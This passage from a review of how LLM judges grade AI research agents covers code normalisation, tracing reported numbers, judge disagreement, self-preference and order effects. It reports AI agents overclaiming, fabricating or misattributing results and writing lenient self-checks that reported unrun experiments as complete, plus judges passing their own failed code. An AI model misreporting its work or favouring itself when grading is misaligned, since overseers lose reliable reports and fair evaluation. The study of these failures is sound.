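Removing comments could have a different effect on a judge that grades one submission at a time. If comments make a judge more lenient in general, that leniency would raise a pointwise score, but it largely cancels in a pairwise comparison because both solutions usually have comments. Removing comments might then reduce false passes by more than the pairwise result suggests. It might also cause more false failures in long research code, where a comment can be the quickest way to find the part that corresponds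 to an equation in the paper.

Benchmark designers could instead tell the judge to ignore comments, but this may not work. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models which of two Python solutions was better, with instructions to judge correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared its own solutions with DeepSeek-V3's and only one of the two had a docstring (a block of text that describes a function), it chose the documented solution 84% of the time. The documented solution was usually Claude's own, but Claude also chose the documented one 76% of the time when it compared solutions from two other models. Some of these choices may have been right, since a documented solution can also be the better one.

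### Normalising the code

Barkhordar and Thapa also tested a more thorough control, called normalisation. Their program parses the code, deletes comments, docstrings and type annotations, and renames local variables and parameters to *v0*, *v1* and so on. It then reprints the code in a standard format. The number of lines fell by 16% to 58%, depending on the model that wrote the code, but every solution by the five main models kept its test result. After normalisation, Claude no longer showed a clear preference for its own solutions over DeepSeek's.

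Normalisation would also undo Moon and colleagues' random variable names, since the original and altered programs would then have the same names. It would not remove unused functions, because it keeps every top-level function and its name. Differences in length can also remain, as GPT-5's normalised solutions were still longer than Grok 4 Fast's in about 85% of pairs. A separate tool could delete code that nothing calls, but this is riskier in a research submission than in a contest program, because a configuration file or a command-line option may call a function that looks unused.

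Barkhordar and Thapa don't report whether judges graded correctness more accurately after normalisation. Moon and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they did. If meaningless names hide faults, replacing every name with placeholders such as *v0* and *v1* may raise the false-pass rate for all agents. This may be acceptable in a benchmark that only ranks agents, because every submission gets the same treatment. An absolute score would require measuring s and f again on normalised code. Deleting comments but keeping the names is therefore the safer first step.

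Normalising code can also introduce errors. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's normaliser broke import statements inside functions, and they had to repeat the affected judgements after fixing it. In a benchmark, a bug like that would make working code look faulty. A benchmark can guard against such bugs by rerunning the code after normalising it and checking that the results are the same, as Barkhordar and Thapa did with their tests. Normalisation also requires code that parses, so a submission with a stray bracket would need separate treatment.

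Neither control removes every claim an agent makes about its code. The normaliser leaves text strings untouched, because changing them could change what the program does. A line that prints "all experiments completed successfully" would therefore remain in the code, and the message would appear in the log even if no experiment had succeeded.

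## Grading experiments from the agent's own report

A judge can in principle grade a function from its text alone, but a reported result is harder to grade. Suppose an agent's paper reports a relative error of 0.045 for its new method. To check this, the judge must find the run that produced the number, then confirm that the run used the new method with the stated data and settings and that 0.045 is the mean error, not another quantity in the same file. The agent wrote the paper, and its code wrote the logs and result files that the judge would check the paper against.

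PaperBench avoids part of this problem by rerunning each submission, which is practical when most scripts finish within minutes. In *Into the Unknown*, agents write follow-up papers to published research. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours to produce, and the judge works from the files that each run left.

The files an agent writes can repeat its mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of kernel function at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of expected experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. A judge that relied on this output would wrongly pass the agent on an execution criterion. The team read the records of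 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 of the same submissions and found that the agents had misattributed most of the unsupported results rather than made them up. An annotator compared 256 numbers from the papers with the agents' result files, and a second annotator independently repeated 48 of the comparisons. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47, which the paper calls misattributed, appeared in the files as the result of a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. Only 6 had no source at all.

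| What the paper reports | What the number is in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Relative error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the baseline |
| An average error over three random seeds | The result of a single seed |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

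The sample deliberately includes many numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed, so it understates how often numbers lack support. After reweighting to correct for this, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers in these papers were unsupported, and 81% of those were misattributed, so about one reported number in four or five would be a real result in the wrong place. This estimate is rough because it comes from so few papers. It may also be too low, because when the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards misattribution.

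We can't tell from the files whether an agent misattributed a number on purpose. We also can't say that it invented the six numbers without a source, because it may have computed some without saving them, and it took others from earlier literature. A partial-credit score doesn't depend on intent. If the judge accepts the baseline's 0.9992 as the new method's result, the agent gets the same credit as if it had made the number up.

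### How well a judge can trace a number

Searching the agent's files for the reported value is a weak check, because a research run can write so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, and 88% of values that the team had deliberately made wrong by changing their last digits.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better. For each number, it received the surrounding passage of the paper, the annotators' written guide and the three best-matching entries from the result files. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers (s = 0.95) and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (f = 0.36). The 19 it wrongly accepted were all misattributed. It rejected all six numbers that had no source, which fits the earlier suggestion that judges detect missing work more easily than faulty work, though six cases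 are very few.

At these rates, the submission in the running example would score 48% instead of 20%. The effect on an actual paper would be much smaller. If three-quarters of a paper's numbers were traceable, the judge would accept 80% of all its numbers, which is only five points too high. This small error would hide that the judge had accepted more than a third of the unsupported numbers.

The team also built a checker that uses no language model. It looks for result entries with the right value, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each entry:

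match score = shared words ÷ √(words in the claim × words in either the claim or the entry)

One paper, for example, reports that a "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. The files contain an entry labelled *half_chain_entropy_bits* with the value 0.87487, which gives a match score of 0.38. To test whether such a match could be a coincidence, the checker repeats the search with up to ten nearby false values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the number only if the match score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high.

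The annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the checker certified only about a third of the supported numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also supported. A benchmark that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore penalise honest agents heavily. The team suggests using the checker to confirm what it can and the language model to sort the rest for human review. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, the checker and the language model both accepted 52, and the annotators found support for 51 of these.

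That agreement may look better than it is, because both methods start from the same search results. The checker's search picks three entries for the language model, and the annotators saw the same three, although they could open other files. If the search misses the entry that shows a number is wrong, both methods may accept the number. The same problem arises whenever a second judge is given evidence that was selected for the first. Their agreement can show that they interpret that evidence in the same way, but not that it includes every important file.

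### How the benchmark's judge checks the files

The official judge in *Into the Unknown* is GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that does its own searching and can open the submission's paper, code, logs and result files. For each integrity criterion, such as whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs, it returns a verdict with a written justification and pointers to the evidence. It grades every submission four times, and the benchmark takes the majority verdict.

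This judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Lee and colleagues sorted the faults into overlapping categories and found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

The justifications show that many of the faults are small. One paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A judge that read only the papers would have no reason to doubt either claim. These failures are good evidence that opening the files helps, although nobody has compared the judge's integrity verdicts with human ones across the benchmark.

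A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the judge examines so few of the numbers. A submission has about 2.4 criteria on number traceability, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues found an average of 147 numerical claims per submission in the 99 that their checker could process. This could matter for submissions like those by Claude Opus 5.5, which failed only 14% of the judge's traceability criteria, not far from GPT-5.6 Sol's 8%. But the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's submissions, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

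Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results carefully and other numbers less so, or its sentences may contain too many numbers for the checker to match reliably. The team read 14 of the uncertified claims and found examples of both, so the question is still open. If the first explanation is right, the agent would receive a better integrity grade than its paper as a whole deserves, even if every individual verdict were correct.

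### Repeating the verdict and changing the judge

The official judge is fairly consistent with itself. Its four verdicts agreed on 90% of criteria, and its integrity decision changed between repeats for only 11 of the 135 submissions. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and rubric.

| Result on the same 30 submissions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
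|---|---|---|
| Average share of integrity criteria passed | 84% | 89% |
| Submissions that passed every integrity criterion | 6 | 12 |

The new judge, Opus 5.5, was more lenient, and the size of the effect depends on the scoring rule. A partial-credit score for integrity would rise by five points, while the number of submissions that pass outright doubles, with seven moving from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. Many submissions fail on only a few criteria, so a judge that marks those as met changes the overall verdict.

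The judges gave the same verdict on 81% of the integrity criteria, but most criteria pass under either judge, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed, so Opus 5.5 may have been too lenient or GPT-6 Astra too strict. The judges also ran in different software with different limits on file access, which may account for part of the gap.

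Some of the disagreement may be random variation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on 98% to 100% of criteria when it regraded a submission, but they tested this on only four submissions. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity decision all four times on 86.5% of them, and Opus 5.5 on 69.2%. Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 submissions in the comparison only once, so regrading them might have changed several of its decisions.

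### Overclaiming and fabrication in K-Bench

Judges also differ in leniency when they grade work on ordinary scientific requests. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models attempt 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three judges each graded all 1,602 runs. Each judge could open the files that the agent had produced and saw a digest of every tool call and error, so it could compare the agent's final answer with what the agent had done. The judges gave scores from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions and an overall score. On this scale, an 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

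| Judge | Mean overall score | Share of all scores that were 8 or higher | Files opened per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 38.9% | 3.65 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 57.1% | 4.22 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 6.38 | 61.2% | 4.12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the strictest judge, rating 22.2% of the runs fully successful. Qwen3.8 Max, the most lenient, rated 48.9% fully successful. The three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, so the choice of judge would have little effect on a ranking but a large effect on a claim that agents satisfy users half the time. No person graded any of the runs, so we can't say which judge came closest to a scientist's standard.

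Pairs of judges differed most on scientific accuracy, by 1.47 points on average, and least on communication, by 0.59 points. A judge can assess communication from the answer itself, but it needs knowledge of the field to assess accuracy. All nine models scored higher on communication than on accuracy, by 1.11 points on average. This is consistent with Brueckner and colleagues' conclusion that the models write better than they do science, but the judges may also have applied different standards to the two dimensions.

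Each judge also chose from a list of 16 failure tags. Judges tagged the final answer as overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments, meaning that it overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. They tagged results as fabricated in 5.5% of assessments, meaning that the agent gave numbers it never computed, including placeholders and simulated data presented as real. The rates varied widely between agents. For example, judges found overclaiming in 6.4% of assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.2% of those of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

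These rates depend heavily on how many judges have to agree. At least one judge reported overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, at least two did in 26.9%, and all three did in 12.9%. About half of the tagged runs therefore got the tag from a single judge, who either noticed something the others missed or raised a false alarm. Without human labels, there is no way to know how often each happened.

None of the 16 tags covers the case where an agent attributes a real result to the wrong run. A judge that found such an error might tag it as overclaiming or fabrication, or not tag it. The low rate of fabricated results therefore doesn't conflict with the higher rate of unsupported numbers in *Into the Unknown*, where annotators checked individual numbers rather than whole runs.

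Almost half of the runs (767 of 1,602) ended without an output file. A majority of judges still called 37.5% of these runs fully successful, compared with 42.4% of the runs that left files. Many of the passes without files may be legitimate, because some requests need only a written answer. But without a file, the judge has to rely on the answer and the digest of tool calls, and it can't compare a reported number with a saved result.

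### From findings to a score

A judge can find a serious fault and still give a high score. K-Bench's rubric allows this because the overall score is a general impression that the judge sets separately from the eight dimensions and the failure tags. The averages look inconsistent at first, because honesty has the second-highest mean of the dimensions, 7.30, even though overclaiming is the most common fault.

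The two figures can be reconciled. If assessments without the overclaiming tag average 8.5 for honesty, those with the tag must average about 4.7 to produce the overall mean. That is close to the rubric's description of a 5, which includes work that "overstates polish or completeness". On the same assumption, however, the tagged assessments of Claude Opus 5 would average 7.0, nearer to an 8, which the rubric describes as honest work with minor unflagged uncertainty. The judges may have considered its overclaiming mild, or they may have noted the fault without lowering the score enough. Comparing tags and scores within individual assessments would help show which explanation is right.

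A benchmark can rule out this kind of inconsistency by computing the grade from the judge's findings. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge marks individual criteria and code computes from those marks whether the submission passes. Once the judge marks an integrity criterion as failed, the submission can't pass, however impressive the rest of the paper is. PaperBench also computes the grade from individual marks, but it uses a weighted average, so strong work elsewhere can make up for the failure. If a rubric asks for a list of faults, its designers could set a fixed deduction for each level of severity and cap the score of any submission with a critical fault.

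A grade computed from a judge's findings is only as accurate as those findings. The judge can still be lenient by calling a critical fault minor or marking an unmet criterion as met. It can also be too harsh by reporting faults that don't exist. Asking for a list of faults lowered scores in Wang and colleagues' study, and a fixed deduction would take away credit for every imaginary fault. But computed grades make errors easier to locate, since a reviewer can check each finding and see how much it changed the score.

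Better records could make the findings themselves more reliable. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the usual paper with a package of linked files, in which every claim points to the experiment that tests it and the experiment points to its raw results with exact values. Its review system automates the objective checks and leaves human reviewers to judge significance, novelty and taste. An agent could still link a claim to the wrong result, but the judge would no longer have to search thousands of entries for the one the agent meant. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend a simpler step, having a program insert numbers into the paper from the result files so that the agent doesn't retype them.

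Liu and colleagues tested their format with agents but not with judges. Agents answered 93.7% of questions about a research project correctly with the linked package, compared with 72.4% with the paper and its code. Their success rate at reproducing the research rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The improvement in answering questions suggests that a judge would also find the right evidence more often with the package, since it has to do a similar search.

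The original paper may also lack details the judge needs. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements from PaperBench rubrics and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. When the paper doesn't specify a setting, the judge can check that the report matches the agent's files, but it may be unable to tell whether the agent chose the right setting.

### Comparison with the original papers' authors

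To test their judge on scientific quality, Lee and colleagues asked scientists who had written the original papers to review the agents' follow-ups. Each scientist received three anonymous papers in random order, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scientists said whether each paper had achieved the goal they had set, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came near the standard of their own work. The team split the answers into separate criticisms, counted how many the rubric addressed, and measured how often the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's.

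| Subject of the criticisms | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Judge agreed | Agreed, as a share of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the stated goal | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

The perfect agreement on the stated goal is encouraging, because the team wrote the rubrics before the scientists had seen any of the agents' papers. But this agreement was easier to reach than it looks, because all 135 submissions failed the rubrics for their research directions. A judge that rejected everything would agree with any scientist who was equally dissatisfied. A better test would include some papers that the scientists considered successful.

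The other two rows show where a rubric score can be too generous. The rubric addressed 125 criticisms of major weaknesses, and the judge disagreed with 21 of them. If these criticisms were right, the judge passed work with a fault that an expert considered serious in about 17% of the 125 cases. The rubric didn't address another eight major weaknesses, so even a perfect judge couldn't have deducted credit for them. For quality and impact, more than half of the criticisms had no effect on the grade, either because the rubric didn't address them or because the judge disagreed. Lee and colleagues did not design the rubrics to measure quality and impact, and they suggest turning the missed criticisms into new criteria.

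None of the three questions asked the scientists to trace numbers through the agents' files. A misattributed result can look plausible in a finished paper, and an expert reviewer may accept it for the same reason a judge does. The comparison therefore tests the judge's assessment of the science, but it can't show how many false results both the judge and the scientists accepted.

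## Self-preference, order effects and blinding

The official judge in *Into the Unknown* comes from OpenAI, as do some of the agents it graded. The three groups of agents ranked in the same order when a Claude model regraded a sample, so favouritism probably didn't decide that ranking. In other tests, though, judges have strongly favoured their own output. Self-preference can distort a benchmark more than general leniency does, because it raises the false-pass rate f for only some agents.

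### False passes on a judge's own work

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias in the kind of grading that research benchmarks use. Twelve models completed the same tasks, and each then graded the output of all twelve, one criterion at a time. The tasks came from IFEval and LiveCodeBench, whose criteria a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the researchers turned each of 5,685 hidden unit tests into a criterion. The judge had to decide whether the program would pass the test, and the actual result showed whether the judge was right.

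The team's measure of self-preference is a ratio of two false-pass rates:

self-preference ratio = f on the judge's own output ÷ average f on output from other model families

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards everyone. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges and above 1.5 for six of them. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns apply the rates to the submission in the running example, which truly meets 20% of its criteria. The calculation assumes the judge recognises 90% of met criteria, whoever wrote the work.

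| Judge | f, own output | f, other families | Ratio | Expected score, own | Expected score, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 20.15 | 48% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 34% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 42% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 48% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.34 | 80% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 23% | 24% |

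GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Anyone choosing a judge by overall accuracy would have picked the one with the strongest self-preference. Its own failures made up less than 2% of the failed tests it graded, so its mistakes on them barely lowered its overall accuracy.

Much weaker self-preference could still change a ranking. If self-preference raises f in the running example by half, from 0.15 to 0.225, the judge passes 18 of the 80 unmet criteria instead of 12. The submission's score rises from 30% to 36%, while an equally good submission from another family stays at 30%.

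The preference also extends to related models. GPT-5's false-pass rate for gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, was about 12 times its rate for other families. In PaperBench, OpenAI's o3-mini graded OpenAI's o1, so a similar preference could have raised o1's scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still came first in the original main experiment, so any such preference was too weak to put o1 ahead there. When o1 was later run without the option to stop early, it scored 24.4%, against Claude's 21.0%. That gap is smaller than the six points in the example above, so it would be useful to check the result with a judge from a third company before treating it as a difference in ability.

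The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed itself on seven of them, so the ratio could easily be due to chance. Several other judges could not have had a high ratio. Gemma 3 27B, for example, wrongly passed 88% of the instructions that models from other families failed, so its ratio would have been only 1.14 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

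### Separating favouritism from mistakes that are hard to see

A judge may give its own work higher marks because the work is better. The ratio avoids this by counting only criteria that the output failed. But a strong model's failures may be harder to notice, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, and this would raise f for its output whichever model was judging. The data from Pombal and colleagues show the same tendency. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the twelve judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for the weak model Gemma 3 4B.

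The team therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios within each group. If difficulty alone explained the false passes, the ratios would fall to about 1. GPT-5's ratios were still 13.7 and 14.7 in the two groups where the judges averaged between 50% and 70% accuracy. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratios in those groups were only 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1, so difficulty may account for much of its apparent favouritism.

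Another comparison used only tests that GPT-5 and one rival had both failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests, many of which share a program. The team's confidence intervals treat every verdict as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Even so, difficulty is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

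These controls can't show why GPT-5 passes its own incorrect programs. It may prefer its own style, or it may misread a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it grades it, so that a wrong answer looks right. A repeated misreading would affect the score in the same way as favouritism, but it would be harder to prevent, since changing the program's style would not correct the judge's understanding of the problem.

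There is some evidence that style matters. The team asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 on programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 on those it failed to identify. However, a program that a judge recognises may also contain the errors the judge tends to make, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

The ratio also varied with length on LiveCodeBench, where it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Research submissions are far longer than contest programs, so self-preference could be stronger in research grading, but no experiment here tests that.

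Some plausible remedies did not help. Having Claude Sonnet reason before giving its verdicts on IFEval raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. Grading one criterion at a time, as PaperBench does, produced slightly more self-preference than grading all criteria in one call. Pairwise comparison was clearly worse than either.

### A panel of five judges

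Pombal and colleagues also took the majority verdict of five judges from different companies. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, most of the ratios also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

The improvement for GPT-5 is probably smaller than it looks, because the ratio also falls if a panel passes more of other models' failed tests. This panel included Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, each of which passed more than half of other families' failed tests. If the five judges made their errors independently, the majority would pass about 8% of other models' failed tests, compared with 1.9% for GPT-5 alone. At a ratio of 4.18, the panel would then pass about a third of GPT-5's own failed tests, not much less than the 38% that GPT-5 passed by itself. In the running example,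 GPT-5's advantage over an equally good rival would shrink from 29 points to about 20.

The true figures may differ because the judges' errors were not independent. Even on tests that every model had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same bad programs. The paper attributes the panel's benefit mainly to its accurate members, but its regression gives little support for this. Across 2,497 possible panels, those with more accurate members had higher average self-preference ratios, not lower ones. GPT-5 alone could produce that pattern on LiveCodeBench.

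### When the judge has the answer

An objective criterion can still be hard to check. To predict whether a program passes a unit test, a judge has to trace the code by hand, with many chances to make a mistake in its own favour. Many question-answering benchmarks are much easier to grade. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using one fixed judge model with a fixed prompt. The judge marked each response right or wrong by comparing it with a stored correct answer, accepting equivalent names for the same thing, which is close to mechanical grading. If the stored answer names one hacking group and the response names another, neither style nor a shared misunderstanding gives the judge much reason to pass it.

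The choice of judge should therefore matter far less on these benchmarks than on LiveCodeBench. The audit's largest effects came from software faults, not favouritism. One benchmark stopped recording a response at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. Changing the rule that extracts the answer from a response moved the scores of affected models by a median of 1.3 points and at most 79.7.

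Research rubrics contain criteria of both sorts. Result match criteria, where the judge can compare a score with the paper's figure, are more like the cybersecurity questions, and code development criteria are more like LiveCodeBench. Self-preference would then be strongest on the code criteria, where Claude earned most of its PaperBench score. Benchmark developers could test this by regrading the same submissions with judges from two companies and reporting the change in scores for each type of criterion.

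### The order of candidates

Position bias also affects judges of code. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, including general models, models specialised in code and models trained to reason before they answer. They found all of them unstable under changes such as swapping the two solutions in a pair.

Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark to show how much the order of candidates can affect one small judge, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the judge's percentage accuracy with the correct candidate in each position.

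| Task | All pairs, correct one first | All pairs, correct one second | Hard pairs, correct one first | Hard pairs, correct one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 67.5 | 75.4 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| Repairing code | 74.4 | 79.8 | 43.0 | 54.5 |
| Writing unit tests | 58.4 | 71.1 | 44.6 | 59.2 |

The judge favoured the second candidate in every task. Order made little difference on easy pairs of programs, where accuracy was above 90% in both positions, but it had a large effect on hard ones. When the code provides only weak evidence, a candidate's position can decide the verdict. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the general-purpose Qwen judge returned a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, so the two orders may cover somewhat different pairs.

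In the same study, some irrelevant notes in the judge's prompt had as much influence as order. A note that described the first candidate as a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at judging written code from 67.5% to 76.7% when that candidate was correct, and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when that candidate was wrong. But the judge became less likely to choose a candidate after a note that 90% of developers preferred its style, or that it was extended and highly detailed. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a flattering description will help a submission.

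### Why order matters more for rankings than for scores

Each pairwise comparison has one winner, so a preference for the second position can't raise every agent's score. If the benchmark randomises the order, each agent appears second about half the time and the effect averages out, though the extra noise makes good and bad agents harder to tell apart. In pointwise grading, a false pass adds credit without lowering another agent's score, which is why leniency inflates partial-credit scores and position effects mostly don't.

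Order effects are more misleading when a benchmark always presents one agent in the same position. The judge in the table would pick the better of two sets of unit tests 58% of the time if that set always came first and 71% of the time if it always came second. A reader might mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

The effect can also build up when an agent uses a judge to choose among its own drafts. Suppose it has four equally good drafts and compares the first with the second, the winner with the third, and so on, always showing the newest draft second. On unit tests, Qwen3-4B chose the second candidate about 56% of the time. At that rate, the fourth draft would win 56% of the time and the first only 8%, instead of 25% each. This does no harm if the drafts are equal, but if the first is slightly better than the others, the agent will usually discard it. The agent then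 scores lower than it would have with its best draft, even if the benchmark grades perfectly.

### The order of files and criteria

A pointwise judge still reads files and criteria in some order. An error message in the first file might influence the judge more than the same message in the tenth, or a run of easy criteria might make it more likely to pass the next one. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested these effects, since both varied the order of whole candidates. Their figures may not apply to the order of files, because choosing between two programs is a different task from finding evidence in one long submission.

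A simple experiment could test for order effects. The judge would grade each submission several times with the files in their usual order, and again with the files shuffled. The same could be done with the criteria. The repeats without shuffling are essential because verdicts can change even when the material stays the same, as in *ShellBench*. Only a higher rate of changes after shuffling would be evidence of an order effect. Comparing the verdicts with human labels would then show whether the effect raises f, lowers s or only adds noise.

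### Swapping the order

The usual control for order effects in pairwise judging is to run every comparison twice, swapping the candidates' positions. Pombal and colleagues did this for their pairwise tests and recorded a tie if the two runs produced different winners. If one run produced a winner and the other a tie, they recorded that winner.

The benefit of swapping the order depends on why the judge errs. The judge with 67.5% accuracy in one order and 75.4% in the other would reach the same verdict on 59% of pairs if its errors in the two runs were independent, and 86% of those verdicts would be right. If its errors overlapped as much as possible, it would reach the same verdict on 92% of pairs, but only 73% of those verdicts would be right. Swapping helps remove errors that depend on position or chance, but a judge that prefers its own code or fails to notice a bug will usually make the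 same mistake in both orders.

Counting the unstable pairs as ties is safer than dropping them. These pairs are more likely to be closely matched, so a ranking without them would depend too heavily on easy comparisons and exaggerate the differences between agents. With more than two candidates, running every possible order soon becomes impractical, but random orders are a reasonable substitute.

### Hiding the author's name

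Hiding the name of the model that wrote a submission may not reduce self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more self-preference on medical answers when the names were hidden than when they were shown.

Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question and ranked them from best to worst, with the names hidden and the answers in random order. Self-preference was the average rank the seven other models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Writing better answers does not raise a model's self-preference score, because both ranks are for the same answer.

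On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Correcting for the order of the answers did not change this figure. For 200 questions, the team repeated the ranking with each model's name shown beside its answer. The table gives the results for those 200 questions and the difference in scores across all 620.

| Judge | Positions gained, names hidden | Positions gained, names shown | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) |
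|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.26 | 2.17 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.23 | 1.11 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| All judges | 1.24 | 1.15 | |

Showing the names reduced the average preference by 0.09 positions, or about 8%. The decrease is statistically significant but too small to matter much. Almost all of the preference must come from features of the answers themselves, such as their style, reasoning or the kinds of evidence they cite. The criteria were not responsible either, since the average preference was 1.26 positions when the judges ranked the answers to 100 questions on overall quality, without a rubric.

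The last column shows that a judge can favour its own work in a ranking and still give it a low score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A judge that is strict with everyone will produce this pattern if it is less strict with itself. If Terra were the only judge in a benchmark, it would therefore give its own model a low score but a better rank than it deserved. Comparing raw scores between judges would miss this favouritism, so an audit should also check how each judge ranks the agents.

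The medical study has no equivalent of LiveCodeBench's unit tests. It compares the judges with other language models, and the physicians' review was incomplete, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher. If two models reason alike, one may also detect merits in the other's answer that models that reason differently miss. Pombal and colleagues' results make it less likely in general that such preferences are deserved, because many of their judges passed more of their own work even when it had failed a test.

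An authorship label seems to matter little for code as well. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that the first candidate came from its own model family, whether or not this was true. Its accuracy at judging written code fell from 67.5% to 67.4% when that candidate was correct and from 75.4% to 73.9% when it was wrong. The note about a refined revision had a far larger effect.

### Filenames

A submission can reveal its author even if the benchmark removes the official label, for example through a file called *claude_notes.md*. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether such names affect grades. Three current models rated the writing of identical documents from 0 to 10, with only the filename changed to suggest that the author was a person, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They rated prose rather than code, but each saw one document at a time, as a rubric judge does.

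The main experiment on self-preference used 90 texts, 30 from each of the three companies' models. Popov estimated how generous each judge was and how good each company's texts were, leaving out judges' ratings of their own family's texts. He used these estimates to predict how each judge would rate its own family's texts if it had no self-preference, then compared the predictions with the actual ratings.

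| Judge | Extra points for own family's text, neutral filename | Further effect of an own-family filename |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
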